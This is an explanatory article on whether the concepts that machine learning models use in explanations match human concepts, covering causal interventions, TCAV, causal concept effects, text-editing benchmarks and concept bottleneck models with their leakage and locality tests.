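# Causal definitions of alignment between learned and human concepts

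## Learned concepts, human concepts and how they can disagree

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine learning model's output in terms of properties that people have names for, such as "red", "wing colour" or "bone spur". Researchers in explainable AI turned to such explanations because the older kind, which points to the pixels or training examples behind a prediction, is often ambiguous. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a red sports car that an image classifier labels "positive". A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced the label, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the label depended on the car, on its being red or on its being sporty. A classifier that reports "red" as its reason resolves this ambiguity only if the variable named "red" inside the model means what the reader means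 by red. This agreement is called alignment, a narrower use of the word than in AI safety, where it usually concerns a system's goals.

### Three variables named "red"

Suppose the classifier computes a number M for each photograph and displays it under the name "red". M may track something else. If nearly all the red vehicles in the training photographs are sports cars and nearly all the others are vans, a variable that responds only to the low body of a sports car will match the annotation "red" in almost every photograph. Testing the classifier on a red van would reveal the mistake. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) caution in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still predict its concepts with high accuracy on a skewed validation set.

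M may also respond to both redness and something else. If it adds half a point for red paint and half a point for a sports body, a red van and a blue sports car both score 0.5, and a reader can't tell them apart from the score. Marconato and colleagues similarly argue that people would struggle to say which of their own concepts matches a variable that blends colour and shape.

The last case is harder to spot, because M depends on redness alone. For example, if four shades are numbered from 0 (no red) to 3 (deep red), M might equal 2, 0, 3 and 1 for them in that order. Each shade has a different value, but anyone who takes a higher value to mean more red will rank a deep red car below a car with no red.

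### What causes the image, what a person names, what a model computes

Marconato and colleagues distinguish three sets of variables. Generative factors are properties of the world that cause the observed input, such as an object's position or the wavelengths of light it reflects. Human concepts are the properties that a particular person recognises in that input and can name. Machine concepts are the variables that a model computes, or that a researcher extracts from it, and that people see with a name attached. The person and the model receive the same input, and each maps it to its own set of concepts.

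Human concepts need not be the generative factors of the data. A colour-blind person cannot distinguish some of the wavelengths that helped to cause an image. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes in the tree that most people know nothing about. According to Marconato and colleagues, redness is not a cause of the apple's appearance, but almost everyone understands it because it has been useful to people in evolution and culture. Pigment does cause the apple's colour, but it is different from a person's concept of redness. A model could therefore recover every generative factor and still offer its user no concepts they understand.

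Human concepts also differ from person to person. A term like "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but mean nothing to the patient. People can also understand a familiar word differently. Developers often take concept annotations from existing repositories, for example, and the annotators may have drawn the boundary of "red" in a different place. According to *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), people who share a concept must agree on which examples go with the word and which word goes with a given example.

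Machine concepts come from two kinds of system. A post hoc explainer starts from a model trained without concepts, looks for variables in its internal state that correspond to named properties, and estimates how much each contributes to the prediction. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts from the input and then predicts the label from them alone. Koh and colleagues built one that takes a knee x-ray x and computes ten clinical ratings g(x), including joint space narrowing and bone spurs. A second function f then uses only these ratings to predict the severity of arthritis, f(g(x)).

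The concepts that a post hoc explainer extracts may also be unfaithful, meaning that they do not reflect the computation that produced the prediction. Faithfulness is separate from alignment, because an explainer could describe the model's computation accurately in variables that no user understands, or offer clear concepts that the computation does not use.

### Seeing and setting

To say that a variable "responds to" redness is to make a causal claim, and the usual language for such claims is the structural causal model. This is a list of variables with an equation for each one that has causes in the model. The equation states how the variable depends on its direct causes and, in most versions, on random noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. With meat on the grill, two of the equations come down to

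flame = gas level × igniter

cooking = flame

Gas level, flame and cooking take values from 0 to 3, and the igniter is 1 when someone presses it. With the gas at 3 and the igniter pressed, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Suppose someone holds the flame at 1 by other means, say by burning kerosene in the grill. To represent this, we replace the equation for the flame with flame = 1 and leave every other equation unchanged. The meat then comes out rare, and the gas level stays at 3.

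This replacement is written do(flame = 1), where "do" is called the do-operator. It differs from ordinary conditioning, which describes what one learns by looking. A cook who sees a flame of 1 on an untouched grill, with the igniter pressed, can infer that the gas is at 1, but a cook who has forced the flame to 1 can infer nothing about the gas. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes the do-operator as surgery on the model that removes every arrow pointing into the chosen variable.

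Seeing and setting come apart most awkwardly when two variables share a cause, known as a confounder. Suppose half of the photographs come from a collection of red sports cars and half from a collection of blue vans. The collection determines both the colour R and the body type S, with 1 for red and 1 for a sports body. Let M be the variable that tracks only the body, so M = S. Among these photographs

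P(M = 1 | R = 1) = 1

since every red vehicle is a sports car. Now repaint every vehicle red before photographing it. Half of them are still vans, and so

P(M = 1 | do(R = 1)) = 1/2

Painting them all blue gives 1/2 again. Redness has no effect on M, even though the two always match in the original photographs.

### Two operations called "intervention"

Repainting a car is a world intervention. It sets a generative factor or a human concept before the image reaches the model, and we then observe how the machine concept M responds. The literature on concept bottleneck models mostly uses "intervention" for a different operation, which is better called concept correction. The user leaves the image unchanged, overwrites the value of M and observes the final label. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, uses "intervention" to mean replacing predicted concepts with their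 true values at test time. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) lists both operations under one heading, correcting a detected concept and editing the raw input to toggle it.

The shared name is justified because a model's computation is itself a causal system, and overwriting one of its variables is a legitimate use of the do-operator. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats correction to the true value as a special case of a do-intervention. But do(M = 1) tests how the label depends on M, which doesn't bear on whether M should be called "red". Only do(R = 1) bears on that, because it tests whether M depends on R.

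Koh and colleagues state that they change the concept inside the model, not in reality. In their hypothetical example, swelling is highly correlated with arthritis but does not cause it. Telling the model whether the knee is swollen can improve its diagnosis, even though causing swelling in the patient would not cause arthritis. De Felice and colleagues warn that when a model attributes a lung cancer diagnosis to "smoker" and "cough", readers may wrongly conclude that coughing less would lower the risk.

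One of their experiments shows that good accuracy after correction is weak evidence that a model's concepts have the intended meaning. They coloured images of handwritten digits so that every odd digit was green during training, then reversed the rule at test time. All the models they compared, including their own, learned the artificial link and failed on the new images. When the researchers replaced the predicted digit with the true one, their own model judged whether it was odd or even with about 90% accuracy. The correction had bypassed the faulty part of the model, which predicts concepts from images.

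A user who corrects a concept must also know which value to enter. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that a correction goes through an internal representation of the concept, and that the relation between the representation and the concept may be unknown unless the designer imposes further constraints. On the scrambled scale, a user who wants deep red and enters 3 has entered the code for the shade below it. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares how far predictions move when someone enters right and wrong concept values. It calls the result "responsiveness" and does not treat it as a direct causal measurement of concept leakage, which is information in a machine concept that the concept's stated meaning does not account for.

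### Information in bits

Other definitions of agreement measure how much information a variable carries about a concept, regardless of how the two are causally connected. They use entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a variable whose outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is the sum of −p log₂ p over the outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has a lower entropy, about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

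Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(A; B) = entropy of A − entropy of A once B is known

Suppose a friend watches a fair coin and reports how it fell. If the report is always right, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the friend is wrong at random one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the report carries 0.53 bits. A report made without looking carries none. But a friend who always names the wrong side also provides 1 bit, because a listener who knows of the habit can recover every toss. Mutual information measures how much a listener could learn from the report if they knew how to decode it, whether or not they actually do.

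The scrambled scale for "red" is an example of this. If the four shades are equally common, the shade has an entropy of 2 bits, and M carries both bits, as a properly ordered scale would.

### Causal and distributional criteria

A causal criterion tests how the machine concept M responds when someone sets a factor, checking whether M changes with redness and stays the same when everything else changes. A distributional criterion measures how much information M carries, in a given population of inputs, about the concept it is named after and about things it should have nothing to do with. The table applies both criteria to the vehicles. "Balanced photographs" are a set in which red sports cars, blue sports cars, red vans and blue vans are equally common.

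| What M depends on | Bits about redness, original two collections | Bits about redness, balanced photographs | Effect on M of repainting a blue vehicle red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redness | 1 | 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| Sports body | 1 | 0 | none |
| Half redness, half sports body | 1 | 0.5 | rises by 0.5 |

Mutual information cannot separate the three in the original collections, but it can in the balanced set, where the blend is also detectable because it carries 0.5 bits about body type. How well a distributional score works therefore depends on the population used to compute it. Concept accuracy has the same weakness. Koh and colleagues observe that a model with perfect accuracy on all possible inputs would have concepts that match the true ones, but a validation set never includes all possible inputs.

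Causal criteria avoid this dependence, but they require someone to be able to set the factor. That is easy when a program renders the images. It is much harder with knee x-rays, because no one can give a patient a bone spur for a test, and an edited x-ray is evidence only if the edit changed the bone spur and nothing else. Marconato and colleagues combine the approaches in their account of concept leakage, first setting factors by intervention and then measuring information in the resulting data.

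Neither kind of test, in the form given so far, detects the scrambled scale, because the scale carries full information about redness and ignores every other factor. Marconato and colleagues' definition of alignment therefore also requires the machine concept to either rise steadily or fall steadily, on average, as the factor increases.

### Reasoning with the model's word

Barbiero and colleagues propose a test for when a person can reason with a model's word as with their own. The test compares two routes to an answer. In their example, a model reads two features of a digit and outputs a 1, which translates as "even". A person can instead translate the features first ("it is not a one, and it is not red") and then work out for themselves whether the digit is even. The model is interpretable to that person if both routes lead to the same answer for every input, and partly interpretable if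 they do so for some.

Suppose the classifier labels the sports car positive and gives "red" as the reason, and the user concludes that a red van would be positive too. If M tracks the body, that conclusion is wrong, even though the user reasoned correctly from the word.

No one can check whether learned and human concepts agree by trying every input. An image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, and agreement on the training examples does not guarantee agreement on the rest. A definition of alignment is useful because it replaces that search with a condition on a few variables. Marconato and colleagues concede that meeting the condition would not guarantee understanding, since a person can misread a well-aligned explanation through inattention or because it contains too much information. They also do not think the condition has to hold perfectly. People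 often communicate without quite agreeing on what their words mean, and how much disagreement a model's user can tolerate will depend on what the explanation is for.

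## Post hoc explanations with human concepts: concept activation vectors and causal concept effects

Most image classifiers have no variable called "red". To find out whether redness matters to such a network, an analyst has to find something inside it that can be labelled "red" and measure how strongly the output depends on it. The best-known method for this is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The analyst defines the concept with example images, so it doesn't have to be one of the network's training labels, and the network doesn't need to be retrained.

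### From example images to a score

Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. To build a vector for "red", the analyst gathers photographs of red things and random photographs, records the activations of both groups in one layer, and fits a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector v is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the red examples.

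The later layers turn the activations a into a score for each class, known as a logit. TCAV measures how fast the logit h of a class changes when the activations move slightly in the direction v:

S = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the logit rises with each activation. The dot product S multiplies each of these rates by the corresponding entry of v and adds the products. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive.

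Suppose a layer has two activations. The red examples lie at (3, 1) and (3, 3), and the random ones at (1, 1) and (1, 3). The boundary midway between them is where the first activation equals 2, so v = (1, 0). If four photographs of the class "positive" have gradients (2, 1), (0.5, 3), (0.1, 2) and (−1, 4), their values of S are 2, 0.5, 0.1 and −1. Three of the four are above zero, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The third photograph counts as much toward the score as the first, although its sensitivity is one-twentieth as large.

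Even a random set of photographs yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random photographs, and discard it if a t-test cannot distinguish the average score from 0.5. In one layer of a standard image classifier, this test removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important for zebras. The method also found a link between "red" and fire engines, and an undesirable one between "female" and aprons.

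The researchers checked the TCAV scores against an approximate ground truth by printing captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on versions of the data in which the captions were wrong at different rates, then tested each network on photographs without captions. A network that had relied on the captions should do badly on this test. For both classes they reported, cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely followed the networks' accuracy on the test. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps of some of the same networks correctly judged whether the image or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

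### When the examples share more than the concept

Suppose instead that every red example is a sports car and every counterexample is a blue van. Let the first activation track redness and the second a low body. The sports cars now lie at (3, 3) and the vans at (1, 1). The boundary midway between them runs diagonally, so v is about (0.71, 0.71). If the network's logit is twice the second activation, colour has no influence on the label, and the gradient is (0, 2) for every image. With the earlier vector (1, 0), S is 0 for every image, so the TCAV score for "red" is also 0. With the new vector, S is about 1.4 for every image and the score is 1.

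Replacing the vans with random photographs would not solve the problem, and the significance test would not reveal it. The random photographs change from run to run but the concept examples stay the same, so anything else the concept examples share can influence all 500 vectors. For example, when Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the executives in the concept examples wore suits and ties.

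The sensitivity that TCAV measures is causal with respect to the network, because the derivative gives the effect on the logit of a small forced change in the activations. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) describes this sensitivity as correlational, which is only partly right, because correlation enters earlier, when the analyst fits the vector and names it. TCAV therefore resembles a very small concept correction, and like any correction it leaves open whether the direction is correctly named "red".

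### The causal concept effect

One way around this is to dispense with the internal vector and change the concept in the image. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

where X is the image and E is the average over images. Each term is the average output after a world intervention that adds or removes the concept and leaves the rest of the image alone. The conditional difference has the same form without the do-operator:

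E[f(X) | C = 1] − E[f(X) | C = 0]

As with the red sports cars and blue vans, a confounder can make this difference large even when the concept has no effect.

Their simplest dataset consists of images of a single bar. The network classifies the bar as horizontal or vertical, and the concept is the bar's colour, red or green. In one version, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars are red. Given enough training data, the network made the same prediction when the researchers switched a bar's colour, so the causal concept effect was zero. But if both orientations are equally common, a network that recognises orientation perfectly will classify 90% of the red bars and 10% of the green ones as horizontal. The conditional difference is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, even though colour doesn't affect the predictions. The TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

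Goyal and colleagues then varied the bias:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal concept effect | Conditional difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When colour and orientation almost always match, the network does use colour, but the conditional difference still exaggerates how much. The last column isn't directly comparable with the other two, because a TCAV score is a share of images and the others are differences in the output. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and label "probably" misled TCAV, but a network with a negligible sensitivity to colour, in the same direction for every image, would also score 1. The experiment shows that a TCAV score is a poor guide to the size of an effect,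 but it doesn't establish that the vector encoded orientation.

The researchers could compute these effects exactly because they drew the bars themselves. For photographs, they trained a conditional variational autoencoder, which generates an image from a code, a class label and a concept value. They kept the code fixed and switched the concept value to get two images, then fed both to the classifier. They tested this method on photographs of bathrooms and showers, after pasting an object into 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers. The true effect of the object was 0.69. Pairs generated from scratch gave an estimate of 0.65, but pairs generated from real photographs gave only 0.35. The conditional difference was 0.84.

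The generative model learns from the same biased data as the classifier, so a request for a bicycle may also produce a car. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this and propose checking that a concept that must matter has a large effect and that a random dummy concept has almost none. An estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong. The definition also assumes that someone can change one concept without changing the others, which is impossible if, for example, two concepts exclude each other.

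### From edited reviews to simulated ones

People can also change a concept in a text by rewriting it. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to change what each implied about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping the rest the same, which produced 15,089 texts in all. Five people then judged each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect now had the intended value.

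The difference between a classifier's outputs for two versions of a review is the effect of the concept on that review. Abraham and colleagues scored explanation methods by how far their predicted effects were from these measured effects. They compared the methods with a simple baseline that replaces the edited version with a different real review that has the same aspect ratings. For a BERT language model that predicted one to five stars, the baseline's average cosine distance from the measured effects was 0.61, where 0 means the right direction and 1 is what random predictions scored. TCAV also scored 1.00. Only one method did better than the baseline, at 0.59.

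TCAV's poor result partly reflects how it was used. The researchers adapted it to predict effects for single reviews, which it was not designed to do. They also fitted its vectors to separate reviews that mention an aspect, favourably or not, from reviews that don't. The method therefore gave the same answer whether an edit made the food sound better or worse, so it could hardly get the direction of the effect right. On a distance that accounts for both direction and size, it scored 0.82, close to the baseline's 0.81 and better than the 0.94 for random predictions.

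Several newer benchmarks extend the comparison beyond short reviews. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies it to the explanations that language models give for their own answers. It measures how much changing a concept in the question affects the answer, and compares this with how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tests faithfulness metrics. It uses pairs of altered models that give the same answer for different reasons, with explanations that fit only one model in each pair.

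*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor to CEBaB. It replaces the human editors with a structural causal model in which a language model, GPT-4o, writes the text as the last step. Its three datasets cover job applications, descriptions of symptoms and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. To change an applicant's education, for instance, the researchers keep the random inputs fixed, set education to the new value, recompute every concept that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the application again. The random inputs include a persona and a text template, so both versions tell the same story.

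Toker and colleagues also score order-faithfulness, the proportion of comparisons in which an explanation correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on an output. The best method matched each text with an existing one that had the new concept value and was otherwise similar, using a network fine-tuned on the same task to measure similarity. It scored 0.74 out of 1. Asking a language model to rewrite the text scored only 0.49, although earlier work had found rewriting better than matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that people and language models edit text in similar ways, so CEBaB partly rewards imitating human editors.

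The two benchmarks also measure different effects. CEBaB's editors held the other aspects constant, whereas in *LIBERTy* changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience, and the classifier may be responding to those changes. All the texts in *LIBERTy* are synthetic, and the five models being explained date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking of methods may not hold for human writing or newer models.

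### Faithful but misnamed, aligned but unused

These benchmarks score faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model rather than the world. In CEBaB, improving the service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised BERT's predictions by 1.42. An explanation of BERT that put the effect at 0.98 would be unfaithful, even though that figure is correct for diners. Toker and colleagues likewise point out that if a model relies on a spurious correlation, a faithful explanation must report it.

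Alignment concerns the concepts in which the explanation is written. Marconato and colleagues apply it to the variables an explainer extracts and shows to the user, and do not require the network's own representation to be interpretable. The network whose logit is twice its second activation illustrates both ways in which the two properties can come apart:

- An explainer extracts the second activation, names it "red" and reports that each extra unit adds 2 to the logit. This is an exact account of the computation, so it is faithful. But the activation tracks a low body, and a user who repaints a van will find that the label doesn't change.
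- An explainer extracts the first activation, names it "red" and reports that it caused the label "positive". The variable rises when someone paints a vehicle red and stays put when only the body changes, so it is aligned. But the network would give the same label at any value of it.

Exposing the wrong name takes a change to the vehicle, and exposing the false reason takes a change to the activation.

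Measuring a causal concept effect does not require extracting a variable from the model, so there is no machine concept to misname. However, a measured effect of "good service" is informative only if the people who edited the restaurant reviews share the reader's idea of good service. The agreement among CEBaB's annotators is some evidence that they do. Edits made by a generative model, such as changing "blonde hair" in a portrait, need a similar check.

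### Concepts extracted first and named afterwards

TCAV and the causal concept effect both start from a word. Unsupervised methods start from the activations and leave the naming for later. Matrix factorisation puts the activations of many images in a table A, with one row per image, and looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

A ≈ U V

Each row of V is a direction in activation space that serves as a candidate concept, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one image. All entries must be zero or more, so concepts can only add together and cannot cancel each other out.

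The factorisation need not be unique. Suppose two photographs have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). One factorisation has the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the first photograph contains two units of the first concept and one of the second. Another has the concepts (2, 1) and (1, 2), and each photograph contains one unit of a single concept. Both reproduce the activations exactly. Someone naming the concepts would see each photograph as a mixture of two concepts under the first factorisation and as an example of one concept under the second, so they would probably choose different names.

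A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a list of features. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many features at once. These penalties would favour the second factorisation above, but neither depends on what people mean by their words. To name a feature, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and writes a description. A common check is whether the description predicts when the feature will activate on new text.

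*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), sorts interpretability claims by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy: association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. If a classifier can predict from the activations in one layer of a language model whether the model will refuse a request, this shows that those activations are associated with refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested, but other mechanisms may also affect it, and the effect may disappear on new kinds of prompt.

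By this standard, a description that predicts when a feature activates is only evidence of association. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which descriptions scored well even for random structure. Switching the feature off and observing a change in the output is stronger evidence, but it shows what the feature does without establishing what it should be called. *TimeSAE* (2026) explains models of time series with a sparse autoencoder, and proves that the explanation ranks the effects of two interventions correctly as long as its approximation errors are small compared with the effects. This guarantee of faithfulness holds regardless of how the features are named.

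To choose a name for a feature, it is useful to intervene on the input, but the intervention must change the candidate concepts separately. Joshi and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in some of their concepts. Under stated assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, it recovers a single feature for both, and we can't tell from more pairs like these whether "sentiment" or "topic" is the better name.

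## Concept bottleneck models: what label accuracy leaves untested

The developers of a concept bottleneck model choose concept names before training, so they don't have to name features afterward. They collect annotations for concepts such as "bone spur" or "red wing" and train one variable to match each. Koh and colleagues proposed concept accuracy on held-out data as an estimate of alignment, but later experiments showed that a variable can score well on this measure without having the meaning of its name.

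### Two functions and two losses

To build a bottleneck, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary neural network and resize one of its layers so that it has one unit per concept. Everything up to that layer is the concept encoder g, and everything after it is the label predictor f. The concept loss L_C penalises differences between the predicted concepts g(x) and the annotated concepts c. The label loss L_Y penalises differences between the prediction f(g(x)) and the true label y. There are three ways to combine them:

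- Independent training fits g to the annotated concepts and fits f to predict labels from those same annotations. The label predictor first encounters predicted concepts at test time.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f on the concepts that g predicts.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C, summed over the training examples.

In joint training, λ sets the weight of the concept loss. When λ is zero, training does not use the concept annotations and produces an ordinary network. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

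Koh and colleagues tried all three on 36,369 knee x-rays, with severity graded from 0 to 3, and on CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For CUB they used 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The joint model was about as accurate as a network trained without concepts. Its root mean square error on the knees was 0.42 grades, against 0.44 for the other network, and it misidentified 19.9% of the birds, against 17.5%. It also predicted about 97% of the bird attributes correctly.

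### What a correction should achieve

A radiologist may notice that the "bone spur" the model predicted is only an image artefact. She sets that concept to zero, and f recomputes the severity. If f uses the concepts as she does, the new prediction should usually be closer to the truth, and correcting more concepts should help more.

Koh and colleagues simulated such a user by replacing the model's predicted values with the annotated ones. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten ratings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent models gained the most when all ten were corrected, because their label predictors had been trained on annotated values, but they did slightly worse without corrections. In the bird task, the sequential and joint label predictors took unbounded scores as input instead of probabilities, so there was no obvious number to enter for "present" or "absent".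 The researchers used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

Corrections can also make predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues cut λ from 1 to 0.01 on the knee data, entering the true ratings slightly increased the error, because f had adapted to values that no longer matched the radiologists' scale. This test can therefore reveal a mismatched scale, as can a direct comparison with the annotations, but it can't reveal a variable that tracks the wrong property, as De Felice and colleagues' coloured digits showed. Accuracy also didn't predict how well correction would work. Replacing f with a single linear layer made corrections less effective, even though concept and label accuracy had been similar before correction.

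### Predictions better than the true concept allows

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee models with a single concept in the bottleneck. They compared each model with an "oracle", a predictor that receives only the radiologist's true value for that concept. If the model's variable contains only the concept, the model should do no better than the oracle. The table gives the root mean square error for three of the ten concepts, and for all ten together.

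| Concepts in the bottleneck | Joint | Sequential | Independent | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Concept 8 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Concept 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

The joint model with only concept 10 was almost as accurate as the joint model with all ten. Its one variable must have contained a good deal of information about the severity of the arthritis besides the clinical sign it was named after. This is the blended kind of disagreement, like the "red" that is half redness and half sports body. A clinical rating has only a few possible values, but the unit that represents it can take any real value, so it can carry more information.

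Margeloiu and colleagues judged the sequential and independent models to be similar to the oracle and suggested that independent training might be the only safe choice. But the sequential model had a slightly lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the other. That could be harmless. For example, a borderline bone spur might get a score between two ratings, and the extra detail would help to predict severity while still being about bone spurs.

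### Fours, fives and the parity of other digits

The digit-parity experiment rules out that harmless reading, because its concepts have nothing to do with the labels. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, on a set with equal numbers of odd and even digits and no 4s or 5s. The correct answer to both concepts is "no" for every image, so a parity classifier given the true answers could only guess and would be right half the time. The researchers trained the concept encoder first, froze it, and then trained a classifier on its two probabilities, which was right 69% of the time. *GlanceNets* (2022) later restated the test in two explicit stages, first fitting the two concepts and then encoding only the other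 eight digits.

The label loss did not update the encoder, so joint training cannot be the cause. The probability of "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary that separates 4s from everything else. A 9 might get 0.05 and a 0 might get 0.001, and a classifier can use that difference even though both round to "no". In the experiment, each concept's score correlated strongly with an image's position along the main direction in which the images vary (−0.72 and −0.67), and that position alone was enough to predict parity with 86% accuracy.

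The effect doesn't require concepts that resemble digits. Mahinpei and colleagues also made meaningless concepts by splitting the space of images in two at random and labelling one side "true". A classifier given the predicted probabilities of 100 such concepts told odd from even among images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with 92% accuracy. With the true yes-or-no labels of the same concepts, accuracy was 78%. Rounding the probabilities to yes or no would therefore reduce the leak without stopping it, since yes-or-no answers to a hundred arbitrary questions can still contain a lot of information about an image.

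Joint training makes the problem worse when a relevant concept is missing. In another of their experiments, the label is positive if at least two of three independent numbers are above zero, but the bottleneck has concepts for only two of the numbers. Knowing only whether each of those two is above zero allows 75% accuracy, because the label is certain when they agree and equally likely to be positive or negative when they differ. The jointly trained model exceeded 90% because each of its two variables had also taken on information about the third number.

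These distributional tests show that a variable carries information beyond the concept it is named for, but they don't identify what in the image that information comes from. They would also miss a variable that tracked a single wrong property, if that property were no more informative than the right one. Later work measures the extra information in bits, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some of it is useful when the concept set is incomplete.

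### Whether the model looks at the leg

Another way to test a bird concept is to check which part of the photograph its prediction depends on. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps showing how much each pixel influenced the prediction of a single concept. They mainly used integrated gradients, which changes a baseline image into the real one step by step and adds up each pixel's influence along the way. In their examples, all from photographs where the model had predicted the concept correctly, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training.

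These were a handful of pictures judged by eye, and the researchers suspected that saliency methods might not suit bottlenecks. A follow-up, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), found that concepts with similar predicted values often had similar maps. A map that covers the correct part is therefore weak evidence that the model used that part for this concept. According to the same study, the models could predict that a bill was shorter than the head even when the bill was not visible.

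The labels may be partly responsible. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the CUB annotations by majority vote, so if most photographs of crows show black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. A network trained on such labels can predict wing colour by recognising the crow, without examining the wing. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) therefore argues that bottlenecks should be tested on data annotated image by image before anyone concludes that they cannot use the right features.

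In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) measured, rather than judged by eye, whether changes outside a concept's local region affect its prediction. They define the local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines the concept. For one test they generated images with up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square, chosen independently so that no shape gives a clue to another. They then held one position fixed and searched for the changes elsewhere that would most alter the prediction for that position. All the networks had perfect concept accuracy, yet the average shift in that prediction was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers.

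This search can produce patterns that no real image contains, so it shows what could influence a prediction, which may differ from what usually does. In a gentler test, masking, Raman and colleagues covered shapes in the same synthetic images, and the seven-layer model behaved much as one would hope. Its prediction for a shape changed by 0.50 when they covered that shape and by 0.05 when they covered a different one.

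In the masking test on bird photographs, covering the relevant part with black changed a concept's predicted probability by 0.113 on average, only slightly more than the 0.107 change from covering an unrelated part. The gap was larger for ten kinds of object in everyday scenes, where the changes were 0.144 and 0.095. In one bird photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the tail was covered. An experienced birder could also guess a hidden tail's colour from the species, but would know it was a guess rather than an observation. A prediction that barely depends on the tail probably tracks something else that accompanies it, as the supposed "red" concept tracked a low body.

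Raman and colleagues also prove a bound on how accurate such a substitute can be. Suppose that s other concepts each serve as a clue to the target, that each clue is present in at least a share β of images, and that the target follows from it with probability at least 1 − α. Then some predictor that ignores the target altogether has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

The second term is the chance that an image contains none of the clues, assuming they occur independently. With five clues, each present in half the images and each right 95% of the time, the bound is about 8%. A model can therefore achieve high concept accuracy without using any evidence of the concept itself.

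A third test, which the researchers call "locality intervention", measures how far apart the predictions for a concept can be on two images where its true value is the same. Despite its name, the test doesn't change the images. The spread shrank as the training set included more combinations of concepts, falling to 0.06 on the synthetic images and 0.14 on the photographs once half of the available combinations were present.

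### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

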